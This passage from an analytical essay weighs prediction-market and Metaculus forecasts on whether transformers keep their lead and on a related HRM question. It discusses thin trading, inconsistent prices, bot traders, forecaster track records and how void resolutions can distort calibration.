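Thin trading fits the evidence better. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Manifold market's trader count rose from 126 to 129, and its total trading volume rose from about Ṁ23,000 to Ṁ25,000. One of the few new comments came from a trader who had sold a NO position after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

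The price also rose less than it should have as the deadline approached. If transformers are equally likely to lose their lead on any day, the August price of 56%, with 502 days left, implies a 74% chance in April, with 257 days left. The April price was only 64%. Nothing that happened to transformers in those months seems bad enough to explain the difference, so the more likely explanation is that few people were watching the market.

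Metaculus' version also has few forecasters. Its forecast was 72% with 13 forecasters in autumn 2024, 90% with 16 in 2025, and reached 98% with only 19 in late October. But one person can move a median of 19 forecasts much less than one trader can move a neglected market.

Manifold's prices also conflicted with each other. On 19 April 2026, the 64% for the Frankle–Rush bet implied a 36% chance that something unlike a transformer would lead by the new year, while Jasonb's market on a significant advance in frontier architecture was at 27%. The 36% should have been well below the 27%, because a non-transformer that led on most language tasks would almost certainly count as such an advance, and so might a hybrid that only kept up with transformers but was better in one important respect.

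A trader could have bought one YES share in each market for a total of Ṁ0.64 + Ṁ0.27 = Ṁ0.91. If transformers kept their lead, the first share would pay Ṁ1, and if they lost it, the second almost certainly would. The trader would gain about 10% with very little risk, although in markets this small a few purchases would have raised the prices enough to eliminate the gain. A third market, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, stood at 15% that day, but only six people had traded in it.

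Automated traders may have helped keep the 27% too high. By early May, the bot Terminator2 held Ṁ94 of YES in Jasonb's Manifold market, where total trading was only about Ṁ1,700. Bots don't yet forecast well enough for their purchases to be strong evidence. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus' professional forecasters had beaten bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments and were still ahead in May 2026.

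The Metaculus figure is probably closer to the truth. Dubach cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformers among the top ten models on any major benchmark. A 98% forecast may still be slightly too confident, because hybrids are spreading and nobody has ruled on whether they count.

In both pairs, while the deadline was far away, Manifold traders gave the challengers a better chance than Metaculus forecasters did. If the HRM market had the same bias, its 9% was also too high.

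The market price can still help a forecaster. The best evidence in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, comes from a forecasting system built by a team called Cassi. The system reviews its answer whenever it differs greatly from the market. This step improved its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, by nearly 0.01. For comparison, the best language models trailed expert human forecasters by 0.017. The test covered general questions, most of which probably had little to do with AI architecture.

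For the HRM market in mid-October, the decomposition gives about 2.8%, including the chance of a mistaken YES. Averaging the log odds of that estimate and the 9% market price with equal weight gives about 5%. Giving the price only a quarter of the weight lowers the result to just under 4%, which seems more reasonable because the market's largest YES position came from a forgotten order.

### Track records

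Manifold's record on GPT-4 is mixed. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written by a Manifold employee just after the model's release, describes a launch-date market that jumped when a Microsoft executive in Germany mentioned the release was imminent. Another market, on whether Bing's new chatbot was already running GPT-4, stayed at 50–60% even though it was.

The worst failure was a market on whether GPT-4 would solve the Monty Fall problem, a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle in which the host opens a door by accident. The price rose steadily for months, partly because Bing's chatbot had solved the problem in one of its modes, and then GPT-4 got it wrong. But a commenter found that GPT-4's second answer was right every time if someone asked whether it was sure. Traders may have judged the model's ability fairly well but misjudged how someone would test it, which is a risk with any benchmark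 condition.

The same employee had met people who claimed to be trading on inside information. One of them reportedly bet everything on a release date and lost when OpenAI delayed the release. Insiders could be more useful on a question about parameter count, since a model's size doesn't change after training.

Broader surveys have done better on benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025 that ranked 413 forecasters. The median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

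Individual forecasters still made large errors on single tests. Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 16th and 41st, overestimated it on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills.

The survey's success doesn't carry over easily to the HRM question. The best score on a benchmark can come from any developer, so a setback at one company hardly affects it. The HRM question depended on a few people working on one design, and past benchmark trends contain almost no information about them.

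Collections of individual predictions look much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* graded twelve predictions about that year. Ten were false or mostly false, one was partly correct, and only Gary Marcus's forecast that AI would fail most of a list of hard tasks was fully correct. But the post notes that people who publish bold short-term forecasts tend to expect rapid progress, so this is not a fair sample.

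One of the ten was the forecast by testingthewaters that inspired the HRM market. It was graded a little before its deadline of 1 February 2026. A forecaster who gives 75% should be wrong a quarter of the time, so one failure is weak evidence about their judgement.

Generous wording can improve a forecasting record just as easily. State of AI Report (2026) counts as correct its prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on "a major leaderboard", because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development board. The report acknowledges that Kimi K3 led on one task and not overall.

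Metaculus forecasters gave 98% to a similar question, *Will large language models become the state of the art* (2023), which concerned machine translation and resolved YES. One such result doesn't show whether 98% was justified or whether the forecasters should have said 85%.

Judging forecasts of unlikely events takes an even longer track record. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to every question like Jasonb's and another gives 9%. If the questions are independent and all resolve NO, it takes 47 of them before the results favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Nobody has asked that many comparable questions about new architectures, so the choice between the 3% estimate and the 9% price has to rest on arguments rather than a track record.

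Void resolutions make the available forecasting records harder to trust, because the missing questions aren't a random sample. For example, Metaculus' two void questions on GPT-4's size don't count toward its forecasters' records.

The effect can be large if developers reveal some facts more readily than others. Suppose forecasters give a 95% probability to each of 100 claims that a private model exceeds some size, but only 80 of the claims are true. Developers confirm 24 of the true claims and deny one of the false ones, and the platform voids the other 75 questions. Of the 25 questions that remain, 24 (96%) resolved YES, so the forecasters appear almost perfectly calibrated even though they were far too confident.

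If unproven claims resolved NO, the same forecasts would have a success rate of only 24%, even though most of the claims were true. A platform that publishes accuracy figures for questions about private models should therefore list void questions and unproven NOs separately.
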